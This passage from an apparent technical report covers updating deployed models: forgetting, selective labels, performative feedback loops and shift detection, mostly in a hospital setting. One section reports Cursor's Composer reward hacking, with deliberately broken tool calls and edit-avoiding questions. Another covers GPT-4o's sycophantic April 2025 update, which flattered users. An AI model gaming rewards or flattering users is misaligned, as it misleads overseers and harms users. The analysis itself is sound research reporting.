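Eichner and colleagues tested these ideas on 1.6 million tweets, with a simple linear classifier that labelled each one positive or negative. They spread the data over ten days and split each day into six four-hour blocks. They also removed tweets so that two-thirds were positive around midnight and one-third around noon. The single model soon specialised in whichever block it was training on and did worse on the others. Saving one model per block from the same training run consistently beat the single model, and matched or beat an idealised model trained on shuffled data. The researchers used the latest checkpoint from each block rather than the average because operators usually deploy models that way.

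The test is less informative about rare cases than about base rates. The blocks differed largely because the researchers had removed tweets, which is label shift, and correcting the probabilities might have achieved much of the same gain without six models. The analysis also covers only convex losses. Eichner and colleagues expect their results to be indicative for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, but do not prove it. *Distributed Optimization over Block-Cyclic Data* (2020) extends the approach to many devices with differing data. One of its methods works well when the blocks have similar distributions, and another trains a separate shared model on each block's data alone.

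One weakness of this remedy for a hospital is that seasonal checkpoints go out of date. A checkpoint for the midnight block is less than a day old when it is next used, but last winter's checkpoint is nine months old in December and doesn't reflect any other change since February, such as a new scanner. Eichner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each block's distribution stays the same from one cycle to the next.

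The other weakness is that separate seasonal models preserve accuracy on a disease when it is common again, but not when it is rare. The remedy scores each model only on its own block, so nothing trains the summer model to recognise a winter infection. A patient who arrives with one in July, perhaps after travelling, would go to the model least prepared for it.

### Cases that disappear and return

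How much worse a model gets at handling a case between appearances depends on what it learns in the meantime. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, Li, Lomonaco and Vaccarella (2026) measured this for a two-billion-parameter language model that translates written requests, such as a limit on how much data can enter the cloud, into settings for a computing network. They froze the main weights and trained a small add-on in stages. They ran the model's settings in a simulator and measured the gap between their performance and that of the best settings a search could find. A gap of 0 means the model matched those settings, and 1 means it did no better than the default settings.

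In a sequence of stages that introduced new kinds of request, a model with no protection against forgetting lost 0.23 to 0.26 of its gain over the default settings on the kinds it had learned earlier. In another sequence, where the same requests kept returning while prices, capacities and workloads changed, the loss was 0.67 to 0.70. Replaying stored examples from every earlier stage kept the loss at 0.07 or less in both sequences and brought the model within 0.05 of one trained on all the stages at once.

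The larger loss fits the earlier account of shared weights. Two requests with the same wording are almost identical as inputs, so learning a new answer to one strongly affects the answer to the other. The model also received a description of current conditions with each request, which it could have used to keep both answers. Adding the month to the hospital model's inputs might therefore not protect winter diagnoses unless the training data also include winter cases. These results are preliminary, come from one simulator, and cover losses before the old conditions return, not recovery afterwards.

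The tweet experiment gives some evidence that a model can recover what it forgets. The classifier adapted to each block again when it returned, so it could quickly relearn what it had lost overnight. However, it had little to relearn beyond the balance of positive and negative tweets. A network might recover from shallow forgetting almost as fast by realigning its output head, but deep forgetting would take longer to undo.

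Even fast relearning comes too late for some patients. Suppose the infection returns in December and the correct answers take a month to arrive. December's cases first enter the update at the end of January, so the weakened model stays in use for two of the season's three months. If relearning takes two updates, it stays in use for the whole season.

Protecting everything the model used to know would also be a mistake, because some old knowledge is obsolete. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating an eight-billion-parameter language model and calls the failure to replace outdated beliefs catastrophic memorizing. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, answer financial questions and answer biology questions, one after another. Self-distillation, which keeps each new checkpoint's outputs close to those of the previous one, was the only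 method that finished with all three scores at or above where they started. But distillation methods did poorly when individual facts changed between monthly editions of Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, handled changed facts best, although it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

Last winter's images of the infection are still useful for training the hospital's model, but replaying any labelled under the old diagnostic criteria would keep teaching it those criteria, so someone has to relabel or remove them.

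### Group differences over ten years of surgical predictions

The best long record of how updates affect different groups is *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which used 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 for fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance drift that differs across subpopulations.

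Davis and colleagues kept one version of each model fixed and updated the other whenever a detector found that calibration over the whole population had worsened. They used a statistical test to choose the smallest adequate correction, from shifting all the predictions to reshaping the curve that maps them to probabilities. The updates never retrained the trees. Over the ten years, they corrected the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

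| Difference between groups | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Sex, accuracy, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Sex, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No clear effect |
| Race, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Sex, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so ended up wider than without updates |

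Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. The updates improved calibration more for men, who accounted for 91% of the operations.

A single correction applied to everyone can favour the larger group. Suppose men make up 91% of a population, and predicted risks are one percentage point too low for men and exactly right for women. Correcting the average error adds 0.91 points to everyone's predicted risk. This greatly reduces total error and leaves men's predictions only 0.09 points too low, but women's predictions, which were correct, are now 0.91 points too high.

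A wider gap did not always mean that the smaller group was doing worse. In 2013, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men, partly because women had fewer complications and correct predictions of uneventful operations count toward accuracy. But sensitivity for readmission and pneumonia was lower for women, meaning that the models caught a smaller share of their cases. Updating the readmission model also lowered its overall sensitivity below the 2013 level, although accuracy and calibration recovered.

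In the study, the pneumonia model's accuracy also varied with the season, even though the month of surgery was one of its inputs. The seasonal pattern in its calibration was weaker.

These results provide little evidence about forgetting in neural networks, because a random forest has no shared representation that could drift, and the updates left its trees unchanged. They show that an update designed for the whole population can affect groups unequally without any forgetting. Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory. They tested many differences without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, and could compare only Black with White patients and women with men.

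### When updating helps rare cases

Updating helps rare cases most reliably when a change affects all cases in the same way. If a new scanner makes every image darker, the model will do worse on rare diseases unless it is updated. It can learn to adjust from common cases, and the adjustment carries over to the rare ones. In the formula for ΔL_r, g_r·g_c is then positive, so the model improves on rare cases even if none of them appear in the new data.

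A model also handles rare cases better when the new data contain many correctly labelled examples of them, as during an outbreak, or when replay supplies enough varied old ones. Adding more data does not by itself guarantee better performance, as the study of added training data for intensive-care models found.

Updating is most likely to harm rare cases when the new data lack them and common cases push shared weights away from values that work for the rare ones. A series of summer updates can therefore worsen a model's performance on a winter disease, even if no single update looks risky. Updating on bad data can also harm rare cases. If a fault in the scanner's software corrupts a month of images, a model that adapts to them learns a false relation, and there are few correct examples of a rare disease to counter it.

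Studies of when updating is worthwhile seldom separate these situations. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared seven policies for responding to drift on 13 data streams. It scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions, and the experiments weighted all errors equally. When the penalty for retraining was small, the policies that retrained most tended to do best.

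If the hospital counts all errors equally, it should accept the update that made 50 fewer errors on common cases and 30 more on the rare disease, because total errors fall by 20. But if missing the rare disease does five times as much harm as an error on a common case, the update adds as much harm as 100 more errors on common cases.

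## When a model's outputs shape the data it learns from

A deployed model can change the data it learns from, as can outside causes such as seasons, new scanners and new diagnostic criteria. A medical model's predictions can determine which patients get a test, and so which cases have a correct answer to train on. Its alerts can lead doctors to prevent the outcome it predicted. When a company trains a chat or coding model on users' reactions, those reactions are to the model's own outputs.

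### Cases that never get a label

Suppose the hospital orders a confirmatory scan only for patients whose images the model flags. In one month, the model flags 80 of the 100 patients with the rare disease and 495 of the 9,900 without it. The remaining 9,425 patients get no scan, including the 20 whose disease the model missed.

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Banks never find out whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid a loan.

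The hospital could train on the 575 scanned patients alone, or it could record everyone else as healthy. Either way, the model's measured sensitivity is 100%, because the model flagged every known case. Training on the scanned patients alone also makes the disease look too common, at 14% of patients instead of 1%. If the hospital records the others as healthy, the 20 missed patients become training examples of healthy lungs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a negative label for an untested patient may reflect the absence of a test rather than the absence of disease. If the missed patients share an unusual form of the disease, each update teaches the model to keep missing it, and replay would preserve the wrong labels.

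Training only on the labelled cases can fail badly even when the population never changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using a model whose single weight θ can range from 0 to a maximum B. Every case is positive, and the feature x is 1 in 10% of cases and −1 in the other 90%. The model's predicted probability of a positive label rises with θx, and the operator sees the label only if θx is at least zero.

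If the operator had every label, the best weight would be 0, which gives every case a probability of 50%. But if training starts from any weight above 0, the operator sees labels only for the cases with x = 1. These are all positive, so training pushes the weight θ up to B. If B is 5, the model then gives the other 90% of cases a probability of 0.7%, although they are all positive too. No later update corrects this, because those cases never get labels.

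Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the unlabelled cases in training. They use similar labelled cases to limit the probability that each unlabelled case is positive, then train against a smooth version of the worst case within those limits. In a simulated loan market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, their method came closest of the methods compared to a model trained on every label. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on accepted applicants alone.

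The limits depend on how quickly the probability can change between similar applicants, which cannot be estimated from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues mostly assumed this rate was known, but in one experiment they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The hospital could scan some unflagged patients at random, but this is an inefficient way to find a rare disease. Scanning 2% of them would take about 189 scans a month and find, on average, 0.4 of the 20 missed cases.

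Choosing which missing labels to recover may work better than recovering them at random. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) ranks missing labels by how uncertain each one is, how much it would change the estimate of the model's largest errors, and how much it costs to obtain. Mansouri tested the ranking by hiding some of the outcomes for loans with known repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in ranked order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% for labels recovered at random.

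Ranking models by their performance on all cases requires an assumption about how much hidden outcomes can differ from observed ones with the same features, and the operator cannot check that assumption by collecting more data of the same kind. Suppose only 25% of cases have labels, and half of those are positive. A model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" will perform equally well on the labelled cases, however many the operator collects, but which is better overall depends on the other 75%.

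### When treatment turns true positives into false alarms

Suppose the hospital has a second model, used to predict which inpatients will deteriorate within two days. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model gives alerts for 160 patients who share a pattern in their blood results, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone with an alert, which prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations in that group. In the records, only 20 of the patients with alerts deteriorated.

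| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with alerts who deteriorate | 80 of 160 | 20 of 160 |
| Patients without alerts who deteriorate | 20 of 840 | 20 of 840 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 12.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 91% | 85% |

The alerts that helped the 60 patients now look like false alarms. The model's predictions were as good as before, but more effective treatment makes the model look worse. If treatment prevented more than about 95% of the deteriorations, patients with alerts would have a lower recorded risk than patients without them, and the model would seem to rank patients backwards.

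The hospital then retrains the model on these records. The new checkpoint estimates the risk for patients with the blood pattern at 12.5%, down from 50%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the alerts stop, the extra treatment stops with them, and deteriorations rise from 40 to 100. Retraining on records from the month without alerts then brings the alerts back.

Adding treatment to the model's inputs would not solve the problem here. Every patient with the pattern got treatment, so the records contain no untreated ones from whom the model could learn the original risk. The loop also reduces the number of positive examples from 100 deteriorations to 40, 20 of which the model missed.

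*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) is an early simulation of this problem, based on records of 130,000 intensive care admissions to two American health systems. It varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, the specificity of a model that predicted deaths fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

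A hospital's models can also make each other less accurate. In the same study, a new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of specificity if the hospital had already been using a model that predicted kidney injury, because preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. When both models were in use, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. They recommended that hospitals record which patients' care a model had influenced (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*).

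More recent work tries to recover a model's true performance from the altered records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, began by measuring how misleading the records can be. They took a published model for hospital patients and edited its data to simulate doctors treating patients in response to alerts and preventing some bad outcomes. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions had not changed.

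Their correction estimates C, the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model caused. If D is a bad outcome and A an alert, the corrected share of alerts that are right is

P(D | A) − C/P(A).

In the example, the model reduced deteriorations from 100 to 40 per 1,000 patients, so C is −0.06. The model issued alerts for 16% of patients, and 12.5% of those deteriorated. The formula gives 0.125 + 0.06/0.16 = 0.5, the original 50%. Similar formulas recover sensitivity and specificity.

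Estimating C is the difficult step, since nobody observes what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how many patients get the treatment before and after deployment and how much the treatment helps them. This requires data on every factor that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no test can confirm that all of these factors are included. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

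In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the simulated doctors ignored information that only they could see, so the simulations did not test the assumption most likely to fail. If that assumption fails, the bias should still be small when the number of treatments is fixed. In a full intensive care unit, for example, alerts can change which patients get beds but not how many.

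A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients and measuring the model's performance on them. This gives accurate figures, but Ansari and colleagues note that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify ethically once they are part of standard care.

Some predictions distort the records in the opposite direction, because acting on them makes them look correct. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient whom a test predicts will not recover. If they do this for 100 patients and the test is wrong about 10 of them, all 100 still die and the records show 100 correct predictions. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* warns that an algorithm trained on these outcomes would learn the test's errors as facts. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore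 evaluates the uncertain cases separately, using experts' judgements of what would have happened. Those judgements can also be wrong, but they do not automatically match the test's prediction.

### When repeated retraining settles

The deterioration model switched its alerts off and on because each update reacted to the effects of the previous one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when such a loop settles down. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they write repeated retraining as

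θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(z; θ).

Here θₜ is the weights of the deployed checkpoint, z is a case together with its outcome, and D(θₜ) is the distribution of cases that arises while that checkpoint is deployed. The loss is ℓ, E takes its average, and argmin gives the weights that minimize that average. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same weights.

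Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- ε measures how strongly the population responds to the model. If the weights of two models differ by a distance d, the populations they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between populations is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases to turn one population into the other.
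- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. It changes by at most β for each unit of change in the case or in the weights.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the weights change. With a small γ, the loss has a nearly flat valley, and a slight change in the data can move the best weights a long way.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) found the same threshold for models updated with small gradient steps instead of full retraining.

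In the deterioration example, suppose doctors treat patients in proportion to their predicted risk instead of at a threshold. Patients with the blood pattern have a 50% risk without treatment, and treatment based on a prediction of θ lowers this to 0.5 − εθ. With the loss ½(y − θ)², where y is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise, β and γ are both 1. If ε is 0.6, successive checkpoints predict 50%, 20%, 38% and 27%, and settle at about 31%. If ε is 1, they alternate between 50% and zero.

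The stable prediction of 31% is correct for patients who receive the current treatment, but their risk without it is still 50%. A doctor who mistook 31% for the untreated risk might give them too little treatment. A stable, well-calibrated model can therefore still be a poor guide to who needs treatment.

The hospital's models don't meet the theorem's conditions. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for them under different assumptions about how the population responds. Also, when alerts use a fixed threshold, a tiny change in the weights can move a patient across it and change their treatment completely, and no finite ε bounds such a jump.

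Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that thresholds are common in medicine and education, and that a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. They show that an operator can instead choose at random among all the checkpoints so far, provided the training method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. No fixed model can then do much better, on average, than the mixture of checkpoints on the data that the mixture produces. This holds however the population responds, but it only covers average loss, so the mixture could still do badly on a rare disease. Whether a patient got an alert could also depend on which checkpoint the hospital drew.

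Outside changes can help or hinder a model in settling. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that a share α of the data comes from sources the model does not influence. If α stays constant, the condition becomes

ε < γ/((1 − α)β).

With α at one half, retraining can still work when the response is twice as strong. But if the outside data vary with the season, the stable model changes too, so each update moves toward a model that is already out of date. Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit data on 30,000 people. A larger share of outside data made retraining work better when those data came from the same distribution in every round, but worse when the distribution changed at random from round to round.

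### User approval as a reward

Companies that train on users' reactions have another feedback loop. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it by reinforcement learning on whether users accept the suggestions. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

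0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and other factors. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each checkpoint and collect the data for the next.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from not showing suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers but creates selective labels, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. If Tab stopped making suggestions in a rarely used programming language, it would collect little evidence about whether to start again.

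In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, that can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before release. Short cycles help keep the training data close to what the current checkpoint would produce. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

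Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live use. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. According to Daily Dose of DS, the rewards can include whether a user keeps an edit or sends a dissatisfied message. The first two gains therefore partly measure what the training was designed to improve. They are also averages over all users, so they could hide losses on unusual languages or tasks.

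Composer also learned to earn a better reward without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. It has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. This is another case of selective labelling, because the model's output determined whether its failure counted. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

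A second exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than in simulation, because users are trying to get things done and notice when the model doesn't help. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less reassuring when users like the exploit.

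Cursor's training has since changed. In May 2026, Cursor said that it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and described a method that uses written feedback to correct particular steps. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor was also training new models from scratch and that SpaceX had obtained the right to buy it. It is unclear whether the five-hour updates have continued.

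### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the kind of exploit that users like in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a single planned update, one of several since the model's launch, rather than part of a continuous training loop, but it used the same kind of feedback that a continuous loop would.

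According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

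A small change in how much each reward counts can change which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher total as long as approval counts for less than a third of the reward. Above a third, the flattering answer does.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, as did its trial with a small number of users, which tracked ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it, and began a full rollback three days after completing the release.

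The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' ratings. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the reward in training and the score in the trial. Average ratings are also a poor way to detect harm to a small group, such as people in a mental health crisis, who may approve of an answer that is bad for them.

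## Detecting harmful shift before labels arrive

Labels can arrive late or never, and the model's own predictions influence some of them. The model keeps making predictions in the meantime, so operators also look for warning signs they can detect without labels.

### What an operator can compare

The hospital can compare the current month with a reference period before it knows who has the disease. It can compare the images, the representations the model computes from them, and the model's output probabilities. For models that use medical records, it can also log which inputs were missing at the time of each prediction and how late the others arrived.

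Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write such comparisons in a common form. The operator picks a measure δ of the difference between two distributions and raises an alarm when

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε,

where P_ref is the distribution in the reference period, P_cur is the current one and ε is a preset threshold. The distributions can be of inputs or of outputs.

Continual learning complicates this, because a change in representations or outputs can come from a change in the patients or from the latest update. To isolate the effect of the patients, the hospital has to run the same checkpoint on both sets of images. Running two checkpoints on one set isolates the effect of the update. A test on the images alone cannot detect forgetting, because an update that makes the model miss a rare disease does not change the images.

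### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates how likely two sets of data would be to differ as much as they do if they came from the same distribution. When each case has a single number, such as a predicted probability, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the operator works out the share of cases at or below it in each sample. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. According to *distribution shift*, a set of course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, samples of n and m cases differ significantly if

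D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm)).

Here α is the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. With α at 5% and 10,000 cases in each sample, D has to exceed 0.019. If the scores of every patient with the rare disease fell to zero, the shares would change by at most 0.01, because those patients make up 1% of the total. The hospital would usually miss the change. The hospital would need about 37,000 cases in each sample for a gap of 0.01 to reach the threshold.

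An image consists of many thousands of numbers, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares such vectors as wholes. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. In squared form,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution P, y and y′ are independent draws from the current distribution Q, and E takes the average. The first two terms measure how similar inputs are within each period, and the last how similar they are across periods. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel.

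Suppose there are only two kinds of image, and let k be 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If the reference period has 80% of one kind and 20% of the other, and the current month has 60% and 40%, then MMD² = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If a disease's share rose from 1% to 2%, MMD² would be only 0.0002, and chance alone often produces a value that large in samples of a few hundred images.

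*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) estimates the averages from all pairs of sampled images and judges the result with a permutation test. The test pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random and recalculates MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original samples did, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

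*Failing Loudly* (2018) points out that kernel tests scale badly to large datasets and lose power to detect a difference as the number of dimensions grows. Operators therefore usually compress the images first, for instance with an autoencoder.

The deployed model can also compress the inputs. In black box shift detection, the operator runs the model on both sets of inputs and tests whether its outputs differ. A model with 14 outputs needs 14 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, so to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the operator sets the significance threshold for each test to 0.05/14, or about 0.4%. Repeating a test over time also makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

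### Choosing a baseline when seasons change

In the earlier example, hard images made up 40% of the hospital's cases in winter and 20% in summer. If the hospital uses a whole year of images as its reference, the baseline share is 30%. Chance moves a month's share by only about half a percentage point, so the 10-point gap will trigger an alarm every winter and every summer, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms. The yearly baseline can also hide a real anomaly, because a 30% share in January would match the baseline despite being 10 points below normal for that month.

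Comparing January with last January removes the expected seasonal difference, but it has drawbacks. The reference data are a year old, so the test also responds to everything else that has changed since, such as a new scanner. The hospital has only a twelfth as many reference images as a full year would provide, which matters most for rare cases. And one earlier January shows little about how much Januaries normally vary. If the share of hard images in January varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test that allows only for sampling error would raise an alarm in about three-quarters of ordinary Januaries. The hospital needs several years of records to estimate the normal variation, but the scanners and the local population also change over that time.

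A third option is to use a rolling baseline, comparing each month with a recent one. Because the baseline adapts to slow changes, this method can miss them, and it tends to raise alarms when the seasons change.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software compares every month with every other month, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one baseline. It measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between months, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and plots the months as points on a map, placing similar months close together. An ordinary January should appear near earlier Januaries, even if it is far from July.

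Even a good seasonal baseline can miss harmful changes in a model that keeps learning. If this December's images look just like last December's, a test on the images should detect no shift. But updates since then may have made the model worse at handling winter cases.

### Single images and whole populations

Out-of-distribution detectors examine each input separately and flag those that look unlike the training data. They can catch a corrupted file or a photograph of the wrong body part. They are poorly suited to detecting a change in case mix, because every patient may look ordinary even when one kind of patient has suddenly become much more common.

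Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits and a detector called ODIN, which relies on a classifier's confidence. They set the detector to accept 95% of ordinary digits. When the classifier had never seen a 5 in training, the detector flagged 80% of the 5s. When the classifier had trained on all ten digits and the new data consisted entirely of 5s, the detector flagged only 4% of them, slightly less than its 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary digits. This shift is obvious when the batch is viewed as a whole, and tests on whole samples did detect subgroup shifts, both in digits and in images of lymph-node tissue.

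In a later, larger study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal images and a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness in people with diabetes. The model's sensitivity for cases serious enough to refer ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could greatly raise or lower its overall sensitivity.

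They simulated such changes and compared three tests: MMD with a learned kernel, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs, and a classifier test. In the classifier test, a second network is trained to tell reference images from new ones. If it beats guessing on held-out images, the two sets must differ. This test did best overall. The table shows the share of simulated shifts it detected after training on 1,000 images.

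| Shift | 30 new images | 100 new images | 500 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases or conditions | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Image quality | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 63% | 84% | 93% |
| Sex | 7% | 8% | 4% |

The network needed 30,000 training images to detect 79% of the shifts in patients' sex, which is not visible in a retinal image. Shifts towards ethnic groups that were rare in the reference data were easier to detect than a shift towards the largest group. But in those simulations every patient in the new sample belonged to the group, and a rare disease whose share rises from 1% to 2% is much harder to detect.

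### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

COVID-19 provided a natural test of monitoring. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. From March 2020, radiologists could easily see that a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs had become frequent and that fewer patients were coming in with other diseases.

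The average AUROC of a model that detected 14 findings on the same X-rays did not change meaningfully. Kore and colleagues also ran an MMD test on a combination of compressed images and the model's outputs. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The test flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and, later, the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The second alarm is expected with a rolling baseline, because by then the reference images came from the wave.

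Performance monitoring alone was therefore a poor way to detect changes in the data. But the result doesn't show that the alarm was better at detecting model failure. A stable AUROC could mean that the model still performed well on the new patients, or that the average over 14 findings masked worse performance on some of them. In simulated shifts between hospital sites, the averages changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more, though noisily. A program extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and such a program can become less accurate when the reports change.

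Kore and colleagues suggest remeasuring performance when a drift alarm goes off. Reviewers can also use the alarm to tell when their labelled sample is out of date. If they label 90 men and 10 women every month, their overall estimate will stay the same even after most of the patients are women.

The test needed a lot of data. In a simulation that added men to the new sample, it never came close to significance with 500 images. With 4,000, it reached significance once the added men made up 40% of the sample. The hospital in this report's example would need about 12 days to collect 4,000 images, while a small clinic might need months. The test was also more sensitive to some groups. It detected the shift when added patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the sample, but added patients over 65 had to make up 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference and warn that such a monitor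 may protect some groups less well.

### Detecting change and detecting harm

In the retinal study, how easily a shift could be detected was only weakly related to how much it mattered. The shift towards patients with other conditions was among the easiest to detect, yet the model's sensitivity was higher for those patients than for the rest (0.82 against 0.58), though its accuracy was lower. The shift in sex was the hardest to detect, and the model's sensitivity was 0.66 for both men and women.

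Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed in a controlled experiment that a change in a model's representations can be detectable without affecting its predictions. They moved the representations of two chest X-ray models only in directions that don't affect the output head's results, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An MMD test on the representations raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the models' scores raised none.

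They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. Across the two models, the representation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score test in 52%. Not all of these changes did harm, as the model's calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration.

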